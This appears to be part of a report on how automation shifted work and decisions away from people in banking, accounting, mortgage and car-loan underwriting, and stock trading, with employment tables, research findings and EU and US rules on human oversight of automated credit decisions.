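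Teller employment stayed stable for thirty years because banks wanted branches and salespeople, even as cash machines approved a growing share of withdrawals. That stability is therefore no evidence that banks keep people in decisions that need judgement. The later job losses also removed little human judgement from banking. Schickling notes that as branches multiplied, banks had hired more loan officers, credit analysts and fraud specialists, whose work involves far more discretion than a teller's.

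Tellers have some discretion in unusual cases. When a swindler persuades a customer to withdraw their savings, the transaction passes the identity and balance checks. But a teller who notices that the customer is frightened can ask what the money is for and call a manager before paying it out.

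## Bookkeepers, accountants and the spreadsheet

The electronic spreadsheet took over arithmetic that two related occupations shared, whereas the dial telephone and the cash machine each took work from only one. Since 1983, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States, who record transactions and reconcile accounts, has fallen by over a third, while the number of accountants and auditors, who prepare and examine financial statements, has grown by 60%.

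### A day's work to change one number

A spreadsheet used to be a large sheet of ledger paper, or several sheets taped together, that people filled in by hand. Rows and columns had totals, and the totals from several sheets went into a larger master sheet. Anyone who changed one expense had to erase and recalculate its row total, its column total and every figure that depended on them. In the radio report *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015), Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, said that one small change could take a day.

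Dan Bricklin thought of the electronic spreadsheet in a Harvard Business School classroom in the spring of 1978, according to Levy (1984) in *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*. He and a friend, Bob Frankston, turned the idea into VisiCalc, a program for the Apple II that went on sale in October 1979. Users could put formulas in cells instead of numbers. *Bringing Design to Software* explains that the sheet then held all the logic needed to recalculate itself, so changing one cell updated every cell that depended on it. Lotus 1-2-3 soon overtook VisiCalc and led the market for five years, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. In 1988 Microsoft Excel was still one of several challengers.

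The spreadsheet saved the most time when someone wanted to repeat a calculation with different numbers. Suppose a company wants to compare all 20 combinations of five prices and four staffing levels. If each recalculation takes a day on paper, that is about a month of work. With a spreadsheet, somebody still has to build the first version, but the other 19 take minutes. Businesses began asking accountants like Sneider what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed money.

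### The official employment figures

The US government's survey of households has counted these occupations since before the spreadsheet was common in offices. The figures for 1983 and 1998 come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (1999). The 2025 figures are calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* by subtracting the unemployed from each occupation's labour force.

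| Employed, in thousands | 1983 | 1998 | 2025 | Change, 1983–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,970 | 1,726 | 1,254 | −36% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,105 | 1,616 | 1,766 | +60% |
| Financial managers | 357 | 705 | 1,432 | +301% |
| Financial and investment analysts | not listed | not listed | 422 | |
| All workers | 100,834 | 131,463 | 163,493 | +62% |

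The comparison is approximate because the government has revised its job categories since 1983. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warns that the 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

The number of accountants grew no faster than total employment over the whole period, although accountants are usually presented as winners from the spreadsheet. By 1998 their number had grown by 46%, compared with 30% for total employment, but since then it has grown by 9%, compared with 24%. The number of financial managers grew far more, though some of that growth may reflect employers giving out the title more freely.

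### 400,000 clerks lost, 600,000 accountants gained

A popular summary of the case is that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. The BBC column repeats both numbers and credits the podcast Planet Money. The episode, *Episode 606* (Kestenbaum and Goldstein, 2015), was inspired by Levy's article. Neither the episode's web page nor Goldstein's radio report on the same subject cites a data series for the numbers.

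The official figures nevertheless support the podcast's 2015 numbers fairly well. Between 1983 and 1998 the country lost 244,000 clerks and gained 511,000 accountants. By 2025 the loss had reached 716,000 and the gain 661,000. The podcast's numbers lie between these, as expected. But the reassuring conclusion that accountants gained more jobs than clerks lost no longer holds. The two changes now roughly cancel out, and there is a clear net gain only when growth in other financial jobs is included.

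It is harder to show that the spreadsheet caused the fall in clerks' jobs. Sigelman, in *How the internet rewired work*, reports that the number of payroll clerks fell by 70% between 1970 and 1980, but VisiCalc was on sale for barely a year of that decade. About two-thirds of the fall in bookkeeping clerks' jobs came after 1998, when the electronic spreadsheet was nearly twenty years old. Businesses also bought other tools to automate accounting, and Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, lists them, from calculators and punch cards to databases and cloud software. The spreadsheet probably explains why accountants took on new work better than it explains why clerks lost theirs.

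### Which tasks the software removes

In *Expertise*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on employment in a job depends on whether it removes the job's expert tasks or its simple ones. They compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, who count goods, keep records of them and work out prices. Both jobs involved routine calculation and contained many tasks that a programmer could write down as rules, but computers raised employment in one and reduced it in the other.

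| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software took over the easy part of an accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the hard part of their job when scanners and stock systems began tracking goods and calculating prices, which left them mostly counting and shelving.

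The theory assumes that people who can do an expert task can also do simpler ones, but not the reverse, and that each worker has to do all the tasks in a job that machines don't do. The hardest of these tasks therefore determines who qualifies. When software removes the simple tasks, workers spend more of their time on the expert ones, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. When it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. These changes in pay and employment are relative to the average occupation.

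Suppose a job has four tasks with expertise scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3, an average of 2. The average for the remaining tasks rises to 3 if software takes over the two easy tasks, and falls to 1 if it takes over the two hard ones. A study that counted only the share of tasks automated would record 50% in both cases.

To score real tasks, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Experts tend to use words that are rare in general and belong to one subject. "Elasticity" is such a word because it nearly always turns up in economics, whereas "pernicious" is rare but appears in writing about almost anything. The score for a word is

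expertise = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is how often the word occurs, adjusted for how evenly it is spread across subjects. A tenfold drop in U adds 10 points. The score for a task is the average over its words, and the score for an occupation is the average over its tasks. A language model then matched tasks from 1977 with similar ones from 2018, and those without a match counted as removed or added. The measure has odd results for senior managers, whose job descriptions use plain phrases such as "prepare plans" and therefore score low.

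Across 303 occupations, those whose expertise requirements rose by a tenth of a standard deviation per decade had wage growth about 1.8% higher and employment growth about 5% lower. Occupations whose number of tasks increased by 10% had wage growth about 3% higher and employment growth about 14% higher. Autor and Thompson conclude that extra tasks raise the demand for workers, while higher expertise requirements reduce the supply of people who can do the job.

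These are correlations, so they also looked at routine tasks, which made up two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared. They used only the 1977 descriptions to work out how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Wages later grew more slowly in occupations where the routine tasks had been the expert ones, and faster where they had been the simple ones. This makes it more likely that automation caused the difference.

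### How far the theory reaches

Changes in expertise alone account for only about 2% of the differences in employment growth between occupations. The theory also applies only if software leaves some tasks to people. Telephone operators were one of four occupations that shrank far more than the theory predicts. The researchers had to leave bank tellers out of the test on routine tasks because they had classified every teller task as routine, leaving none to score.

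The inventory clerks are a weak example. The U.S. Census Bureau's count of them fell from 532,000 in 1983 to 452,000 in 1998, while computers were spreading through offices and warehouses. The increase must have come later, or partly from a broader definition of the job. Sigelman credits online shopping with creating hundreds of thousands of warehouse and delivery jobs, and that growth would have required more stock clerks regardless of their expertise.

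Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's work is elastic, but acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because demand was saturated. This is plausible, since a company needs only one set of books however cheap bookkeeping becomes. But weaker demand would normally push pay down, and the clerks' pay rose. Employers may have kept their most skilled clerks, which would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson could not separate this effect from a real increase in what the job pays.

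Whatever the cause, the number of jobs and the amount of thinking in them moved in opposite directions. The number of accounting clerks fell and those who remained spent more of their time solving problems, while the number of inventory clerks rose as computers took over the parts of their job that required judgement. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson quote an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse in 2013 as saying "we don't think for ourselves".

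### New decisions, and people still making them

Once recalculation was easy, people also used it for decisions that few had based on detailed numbers before. Goldstein reports that doctors used spreadsheets for anaesthesia calculations and that a casino used one to decide where to put its slot machines. On Wall Street, bankers tested one way of structuring a merger after another. According to the BBC column, many jobs in high finance depend on comparing numerical scenarios and barely existed before the electronic spreadsheet.

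Nobody has counted these decisions, so the evidence that they multiplied comes from testimony and the growth of financial jobs. But people clearly made nearly all of them, even as software did nearly all of the arithmetic. A cash machine approves a withdrawal itself, whereas a spreadsheet only calculates what would follow from a choice. The casino manager still picked the assumptions, read the result and decided where the machines went. The spreadsheet complemented accountants because it made their judgement useful in many more cases.

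People had less control than this suggests, because they could make every decision and still be badly misled by a formula that nobody had checked. *Bringing Design to Software* notes that a spreadsheet's intermediate calculations are invisible unless the user chooses to examine them. At JP Morgan, a spreadsheet for measuring risk divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the risks looked half as large as they should have, and the error contributed to a $6 billion loss.

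### AI in bookkeeping and audit

AI may change which accounting tasks are left to people. Autor and Thompson point out that earlier software could only follow rules that programmers wrote out, while AI can learn from examples to do things that people can't fully explain. AI could therefore take over the problem-solving that supported accounting clerks' pay. If it takes over the expert tasks and leaves the simple ones, their theory predicts more jobs at lower pay. They also consider a future in which machines do expert work so cheaply that human expertise loses its economic value, which would put both jobs and pay at risk.

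The clearest signs of change so far are in hiring. Research described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession* found that companies that hire people to build or run AI systems reduce their demand for traditional accounting staff in tax, audit and financial reporting. The researchers expect fewer but more productive accountants. Companies that use more AI in accounting also file their annual reports about five days sooner, and a typical one pays about $425,000 less for its audit. Companies that adopt AI may be better run in other ways, so AI may not account for all of the savings.

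Employment has not collapsed. FRED shows 890,000 full-time bookkeeping clerks in 2025, up from 657,000 in 2019, although the series is volatile and fell by a tenth in 2024. Employment in accounting and bookkeeping firms has also grown every year since 2021, but by only 1% in 2025, according to FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026). Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* gives a projected loss of about 6% of clerks' jobs over ten years, a slower decline than the average since 1983.

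There is less evidence on junior staff. Free Market Alternative (2026), a blog, quotes a 6% fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI over the three years after ChatGPT appeared. Its examples are software developers and customer-service agents, so the figure can't be applied directly to accounting.

Accounting also had a shortage of recruits before ChatGPT. Fortune (2022) reported that the number of employed accountants and auditors fell by 17% between 2019 and 2021, while companies kept trying to hire. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting majors fell from 22% of undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10% to 16%. Earlier software may have contributed to this, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*. With fewer students choosing the profession,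 a fall in the number of junior accountants would not by itself show that AI had replaced them.

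## Loan approval and automated underwriting

In the 1990s, American mortgage lenders began using software to make much of the decision about whether to lend. A spreadsheet, by contrast, can calculate what a bank would lose if a borrower stopped paying, but a person still has to decide whether to make the loan. These decisions matter greatly to the economy because they determine who can buy a house and influence what houses cost.

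### A mortgage application before and after 1995

Underwriting means judging whether to make a loan and on what terms. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that people still did most of the underwriting for American mortgages in the early 1990s. A loan officer took the application and collected evidence of the applicant's income, debts and savings. An underwriter then checked the file against guidelines. Most lenders followed those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. One guideline usually capped the debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes to debt payments, at 36%.

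Applications that met every limit were easy to approve. In borderline cases, the underwriter had to judge whether, for example, a large down payment made up for heavy debts. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) quotes the developers of an early computer system, who described underwriting as "an art that is taught from one generation of underwriters to the next".

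Freddie Mac began testing its Loan Prospector system with lenders in 1994 and released it in 1995, about when Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter. With Loan Prospector, an application went through these steps:

1. The lender's staff collected the applicant's details as before and entered them into a computer.
2. The system estimated the risk with a statistical model whose rules the lender could not see.
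3. For most conventional loans, it returned either "accept" or "caution".
4. After an "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. After a "caution", an underwriter examined the file by hand and could still approve it.

People therefore still gathered information, the first stage of the decision loop, but judged the risk only in cases the system referred to them. Some lenders ran every application through one of the systems, even those for loans they did not plan to sell, and underwrote by hand only the ones it didn't accept.

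The new rules changed who could borrow. One early applicant, Louise Beyler of Georgia, was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a house for $105,500. The payments would take nearly 45% of her income, so many lenders would have refused her. With automated underwriting, she got approval in three days.

Lenders adopted the systems slowly at first. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in 1995, and several lenders complained that it saved them nothing. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. Then falling interest rates set off a wave of refinancing in 1998. In earlier waves, lenders had needed to hire many underwriters, who were scarce, a shortage like the one AT&T had feared with operators. Usage of the systems rose sharply and levelled off at about 60% of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. In 2023 their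 systems underwrote around two-thirds of all new American mortgages.

### Underwriters against a one-page worksheet

The first attempts at automation copied underwriters. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, built a system by observing how its experts decided, and began using it widely in 1993. Such systems were fast and consistent, but Foote and colleagues describe them as a dead end, because their developers had hardly considered whether the underwriters' method was any good.

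Other companies collected the records of many past loans and estimated which characteristics predicted default. An individual underwriter could hardly learn this from experience because mortgage defaults are rare. In these models, credit scores and down payments were good predictors, while the debt-to-income ratio added little. Foote and colleagues explain that borrowers typically default when they lose their income and also owe more than the house is worth. Someone who loses a job can't make the payments, even if they were low relative to the borrower's income when the loan was made.

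Freddie Mac put these findings into a one-page worksheet that added up "risk units" for each loan. A total of 15 or less met its standards. Foote and colleagues work through three hypothetical applications:

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the house's value | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| Credit score | over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | over 790 (−16) |
| Debt-to-income ratio | over 50.5% (+30) | below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
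| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | fixed (0) | fixed (0) | adjustable (+6) |
| Total | 14, accept | 17, too risky | 15, accept |

An underwriter applying the old 36% limit would probably have preferred loan B, the only one the worksheet turns down.

Freddie Mac tested the worksheet against human underwriters after it bought about 1,000 mortgages from one lender and came to doubt their quality. Scoring a sample of 700 with the worksheet took a few hours, while the underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Both approved about half of the loans, but often different ones. Over the next three years, the foreclosure rate on loans the worksheet had marked as too risky was almost three times that of the loans it had passed. A published account of the test compared the underwriters' ratings to flipping coins, because the loans they rejected performed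 about as well as those they approved.

Freddie Mac later ran two versions of Loan Prospector on the same mortgages:

| Assessed by | Share accepted | Serious delinquency among accepted loans (all loans = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | about 0.2 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | over 87% | 0.70 |

The underwriters and the 1995 version agreed on about 52% of the loans. If each had chosen at random, accepting the same number as they actually did, they would have agreed on 50%.

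The test is limited because Freddie Mac was evaluating its own product and all the mortgages came from one lender, under a programme for underserved borrowers. The lender had already approved them all, so the sample presumably lacked the plainly bad applications that a person would easily spot. But borrowers' later payment records are an objective measure, and the differences are very large.

The higher acceptance rate mattered as much as the accuracy. The referral rate for these loans fell from 55% in 1995 to less than 13% in 2000, so underwriters would have seen fewer than a quarter as many files. Freddie Mac left fewer decisions to people as it came to trust the model, but it did not replace the system or change the underwriters' formal role.

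### The same rules for every lender

Automation could have affected the housing market by making approval faster or by changing the approval rules. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separate the two effects by using the fact that Loan Prospector had new statistical rules from the start, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing guidelines. Lenders tended to choose the system of whichever company already bought most of their loans, so their choice probably had little to do with local house prices.

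After 1994, early users of Loan Prospector made larger loans to borrowers with similar incomes in the same ZIP code than early users of Desktop Underwriter did. The share of Loan Prospector users' loans worth more than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 22%. Where these lenders' combined market share was 4.4 points higher, house prices had risen about 1.8% more by 1996. Prices did not differ in this way before Loan Prospector arrived, and they did not rise more where lenders had adopted Desktop Underwriter. The price increase therefore came from the new rules rather than from automation itself.

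The systems also made lenders more alike. Under the old guidelines each lender had some discretion, so one lender's mistakes were partly independent of another's. Two lenders using Loan Prospector applied the same standards, and any change Freddie Mac made reached both at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in two counties moved more closely together if early users of Loan Prospector had large market shares in both. The effect was small, with a typical difference in those shared market shares changing the correlation by about one percentage point. Large market shares for Desktop Underwriter users had no such effect until Fannie Mae adopted similar rules in the late 1990s.

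Economists disagree about how much the looser lending requirements that came with automated underwriting contributed to the housing boom of the 2000s. The Boston Fed's summary of *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* concludes that they did not contribute, because they came years before the boom and mainly helped people with low current incomes. In the 2000s, mortgages grew at similar rates for rich and poor, which suggests that everyone expected prices to keep rising. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that lenders adopted the systems gradually and that the new rules increased borrowing at every income level. They calculate that the rules could account for a 16% rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005.

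The local effect in the mid-1990s is better established than the national figure, which assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones and that more lending did not push up interest rates. In both studies, though, the systems changed who could borrow and how much. Much of the influence over those decisions passed from thousands of underwriters to the few people who set the rules at two companies.

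### Lending jobs and loan volumes

Lending still employs many people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Officers* counts 283,000 loan officers in 2025, including loan underwriters, and projects 1% growth by 2035. Much of their work is selling loans and guiding customers through the process. The bureau says underwriting software makes a recommendation, which the loan officer reviews before making the final decision. For simple consumer loans, the underwriting may be fully automatic. If officers hardly ever depart from the recommendation, their final decision is only nominal oversight, however many officers are employed.

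Figures for loan clerks, who interview applicants, check references and prepare documents, cover a longer period. The employer survey in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* counted 179,080 of them in May 2003, 239,810 in May 2007 and 186,240 in May 2011.

| | Loan clerks, from employers | Full-time loan clerks, from households | Number of home-purchase loans |
|---|---|---|---|
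| 2000 | | 120,000 | rising since 1990 |
| 2003 | 179,080 | 179,000 | still rising |
| 2007 | 239,810 | 122,000 | past its 2005 peak |
| 2011 | 186,240 | 110,000 | well below the peak |
| 2025 | | 78,000 | |

The employer figures broadly follow the loan volumes that Foote and colleagues describe. Clerk numbers grew by 34% in the last years of the housing boom and fell by 22% after it ended. Use of the underwriting systems had already levelled off by then, and under the labour identity, employment rises and falls with the number of cases when the referral rate is steady. The household figures from FRED are as erratic as those for tellers. They rose by almost half between 2002 and 2003, probably because job categories were revised. The low figure for 2025 may reflect further automation, but high interest rates had also reduced mortgage lending.

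Clerks kept their jobs partly because the software did little of the total work. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that it shortened the time from application to closing by only three or four days. People still had to collect payslips, verify them and arrange the closing. Judging the risk was the most important part of the process for the economy but a modest part of the labour, so lenders could automate it without much effect on employment.

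### The hard cases in car lending

American car lenders refer applications in much the same way. Most buyers apply through a dealer, who sends the application to several lenders. According to Khoei's *When Models Fail* (2025), a lender's software approves the clean applications, rejects the clearly risky ones and sends the rest to a credit analyst. It refers an application when the terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, or when data are missing or inconsistent, for example when a Social Security number doesn't match the address. The analyst, who can't fully see how the software assessed the application, may call the dealer to clear up a discrepancy, or approve the loan if the buyer makes a larger down payment.

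Lenders vary widely in how many applications they refer to human underwriters. Capital One and Ford Credit automate almost all of their underwriting, while Nissan's finance company underwrites more than half of its loans by hand. These shares hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, even though the technology improved rapidly.

Lenders may refer difficult applications to people because people decide them better. Research on lending once gave this some support. An economist writing for the World Economic Forum (2014) found that loan officers were valuable even alongside a model with over 700 data points on each borrower, and called lending "one area where man can still beat the machines".

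In 2013, one of the ten biggest American car lenders introduced software that could underwrite loans without human involvement. The lender kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to either a human or the software. About two million applications led to some 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report in *Rise of the Machines* that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the human underwriters' loans.

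Jansen and colleagues showed in an earlier presentation that profitability rose by 2.7 percentage points from 26.4%, and the default rate fell by 1.6 points. The software also charged about 0.44 points more interest, so part of the extra profit came from higher prices rather than better judgement. Higher payments would normally cause more defaults, but defaults fell, so the software probably chose safer borrowers too. Many of the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues had to project their defaults with a model. The projections don't seem to explain the higher profitability, because the difference was 2.8 points among loans that had already ended.

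Human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results became much worse, while the software's stayed fairly stable. After allowing for other differences between loans, the software's advantage in profitability was about 4.2 percentage points for applicants with low credit scores and high debts, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else. If lenders divided the work by skill, they would give the riskier and more complex loans to the software and could assign the rest to either.

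Part of the underwriters' disadvantage came from incentives rather than ability. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, so underwriters who wanted to win business had a reason to approve risky borrowers just below that limit, and they did so at lower interest rates. Just below the limit, loans approved by the software had a default rate after three years that was 8 percentage points lower, a reduction of 38%. Better incentives might have narrowed the gap, but a lender can also remove the conflict of interest by automating the decision.

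The experiment compared people working alone with software working alone, so the two might still do better together. Jansen and colleagues cite another field experiment in which human discretion slightly improved on a machine's recommendations. An analyst who phones a dealer about a suspicious address also gets information the software never had. People may well be useful in such cases because they can find out more, even if they are worse at weighing what is already in the file.

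### When the pandemic broke the models' assumptions

A model trained on past loans may fail when economic conditions change. In 2020 the pandemic closed whole industries, while government payments and pauses on debt repayments kept credit scores artificially high. Khoei tested whether human underwriters performed better than models in these conditions.

Lenders normally assign different kinds of applicants to human underwriters and to software, so comparing their results directly is misleading. Khoei instead studied the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, where the chance of automated underwriting jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan, it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers just above and just below a cutoff are nearly identical, so a difference in their defaults can reveal the effect of automation. Khoei examined about 180,000 new-car loans near the cutoffs,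 and separately compared fully automated lenders with those that used both human and automated underwriting.

| Percentage points | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra defaults on automated loans, near the cutoffs | 3.6 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| Extra defaults at fully automated lenders | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Average default rate of all loans near the cutoffs | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

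The first two rows show how much worse automated loans did after the pandemic began than before. In normal times, there had been no significant difference near the cutoffs. This fits the earlier experiment because borrowers near the cutoffs had fairly good credit scores.

The estimates near the cutoffs are suspiciously large. An increase of 14.3 points is more than five times the average default rate in the same sample. An effect that large is possible because the method measures only the small group of borrowers whose treatment depended on the cutoff. The comparison between lenders is a safer guide to the size of the problem, although fully automated lenders may have differed from the others in ways that mattered during the pandemic. Both comparisons still find an effect in the same direction.

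Underwriters may have done better because they approved smaller loans for shorter periods and required larger down payments than the software did. Khoei argues that they could discount inflated credit scores and anticipate layoffs in the worst-hit industries, whereas lenders could not retrain the models without new repayment data. The extra defaults at fully automated lenders were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or small down payments. In normal times, software had done better than underwriters with similar borrowers.

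The advantage of human underwriting narrowed once lenders had newer data for their models. Lenders that used both human and automated underwriting reduced the automated share of their loans by only 2.6 percentage points, because their underwriters were already busy and new ones take a long time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to shift loans to. Human judgement can protect a lender from an unexpected shock only if the lender pays for spare underwriters in the years when software does as well or better, and a lender competing on cost has little reason to do that.

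### What the law gives a rejected applicant

American law entitles rejected loan applicants to reasons, but it does not require a person to make the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses the loan, it must give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. A lender may comply without anyone reading the application if its software can identify the true reasons.

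Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article still allows such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, where a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, applicants can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can therefore reach a person, but usually only after the software has refused them, and only if they ask.

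Lenders might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would not count as having made a decision. Formal approval by the lender's staff therefore doesn't settle whether a decision is automated, because the test is what actually determines the outcome.

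The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classifies as high-risk unless they are used to detect fraud. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and lenders must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, override its output and stop it. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

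Even then, the Act will not require a person to decide each application. It also does not set the number of overseers, whereas aviation rules set the number of pilots in a cockpit. A lender could comply by having a small team monitor millions of automated decisions and intervene in very few, so people would make almost none of the decisions.

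## Stock exchanges and algorithmic trading

Speed has removed people from most individual decisions in share trading. Share prices can change many times in a second, so a trading system that waited for a person's answer would often act on an outdated price. A lender can take days to decide on a loan, which leaves time to refer difficult applications to a person. Trading decisions involved more judgement than a telephone operator's, because people on the exchange floor used to set the prices.

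### How a specialist set prices

Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used to have a specialist, a trader who ran the market in that stock from a fixed post on the floor. The specialist kept a list of waiting orders, announced the highest price any buyer would pay and the lowest any seller would accept, and matched buyers with sellers. Specialists also had a duty to keep "fair and orderly markets", according to WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*. This could mean trading with their own firm's money when nobody else would trade.

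Suppose a broker came to the post with 5,000 shares to sell, but the buyers on the list wanted only 1,000 at the current price of $20. The specialist could ask other brokers nearby, find one who would take 2,500 at $19.95, and buy the last 1,500 for the specialist's own firm. To decide whether to buy those shares, the specialist had to guess whether the seller knew something bad about the company or just needed cash.

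Electronic exchanges split this job in two. A computer matches orders by ranking them by price, usually with earlier orders first where prices are equal, and making a trade whenever a buyer's price meets a seller's. Trading firms' software sets the prices by posting offers to buy and sell and constantly revising them. According to the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, these firms often cancel a very high percentage of their orders. Many exchanges pay them a small rebate when one of their orders leads to a trade.

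### The NYSE's late and sudden change

By 2010, stocks listed on Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival, had traded in a highly automated way for over a decade. On the NYSE, people on the floor handled most trades in its stocks until October 2006. Regulation had helped protect them, because other markets generally couldn't complete a trade at a worse price than the one quoted on the floor, even if they had to wait for someone there to respond. In 2005 the SEC removed this protection for manual quotes, so faster markets no longer had to wait.

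The SEC compared trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after the change:

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading (January 2005, October 2009) | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time to complete a small order (same months) | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Shares traded per day | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Shares per trade | 724 | 268 |

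Trading in these stocks nearly tripled, but by these figures the NYSE's volume fell from about 1.7 billion shares a day to 1.5 billion. The growth went to automated markets, so the specialists did not benefit from it.

Trades also became much smaller, partly because software splits large orders into pieces. If the average trade had stayed at 724 shares, there would have been about 8 million trades a day in 2009 instead of 22 million. The human share of decisions therefore fell partly because machines make several small decisions where a person would have made one.

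### Why more staff could not help

In 2009, trades averaged about 940 a second over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. People could in principle have handled that volume. At ten seconds a trade, it would have taken roughly 9,400 people working without a break, and telephone companies had once employed far more operators than that.

Human traders could not have matched the speed of electronic exchanges. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal, such as a light coming on, and hiring more people doesn't shorten that time. By 2010 some exchanges had cut their average response time to less than a thousandth of a second.

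Slow traders also lose money to fast ones. Suppose a human market maker, someone who stands ready to both buy and sell, offers to sell 1,000 shares at $20.05. News then raises the stock's value to $20.10. A fast machine can buy all the shares before the market maker finishes reading the headline, and the market maker loses $50. The market maker could quote worse prices as protection, but customers would go elsewhere. Once some firms have fast machines, their competitors need them too, even if investors gain little from the extra speed.

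The speed of trading still depends partly on how people choose to run a market. The economist Eric Budish said at a symposium that in the move from people to machines, "we forgot to put time into units" (Harvard SEAS, *An economy of algorithms*, 2017). An exchange could collect orders and match them at fixed intervals, so that a lead of one millisecond would rarely matter. But people could return to making individual trading decisions only if the intervals were long enough for them to think.

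### Goldman Sachs's 600 traders

The best-known figure for jobs comes from the same symposium. Marty Chavez, an executive at Goldman Sachs, said the bank had 600 people making markets in American stocks in 2000 and now had two, "and a lot of software". MIT Technology Review (2017) reported that 200 computer engineers supported the trading programs. With the engineers included, the number of people fell by two-thirds, from 600 to 202, rather than by more than 99%. Chavez also said that one engineer could replace four currency traders. At that rate, 150 engineers would replace 600 traders, reasonably close to the 200 reported.

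The remaining two were only some of Goldman's equity traders. Chavez was describing market making in ordinary shares. In a later interview, Goldman Sachs' *Marty Chavez Podcast*, he said that very large trades and customised derivatives were much less electronic. The number of people in the whole equities business, including support staff, had been "relatively stable" for 20 years while volumes grew enormously. In 2023 the bank still had executives running several kinds of equity trading, according to Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs reshuffles equity unit executives after top trader Montesano's exit*.

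Chavez gave no headcount for the whole business, and a bank has reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. But the two claims are compatible if the bank hired engineers and other staff as it lost traders. By 2017 about a third of Goldman's workforce, or 9,000 people, were computer engineers, though most of them can't have replaced 600 stock traders.

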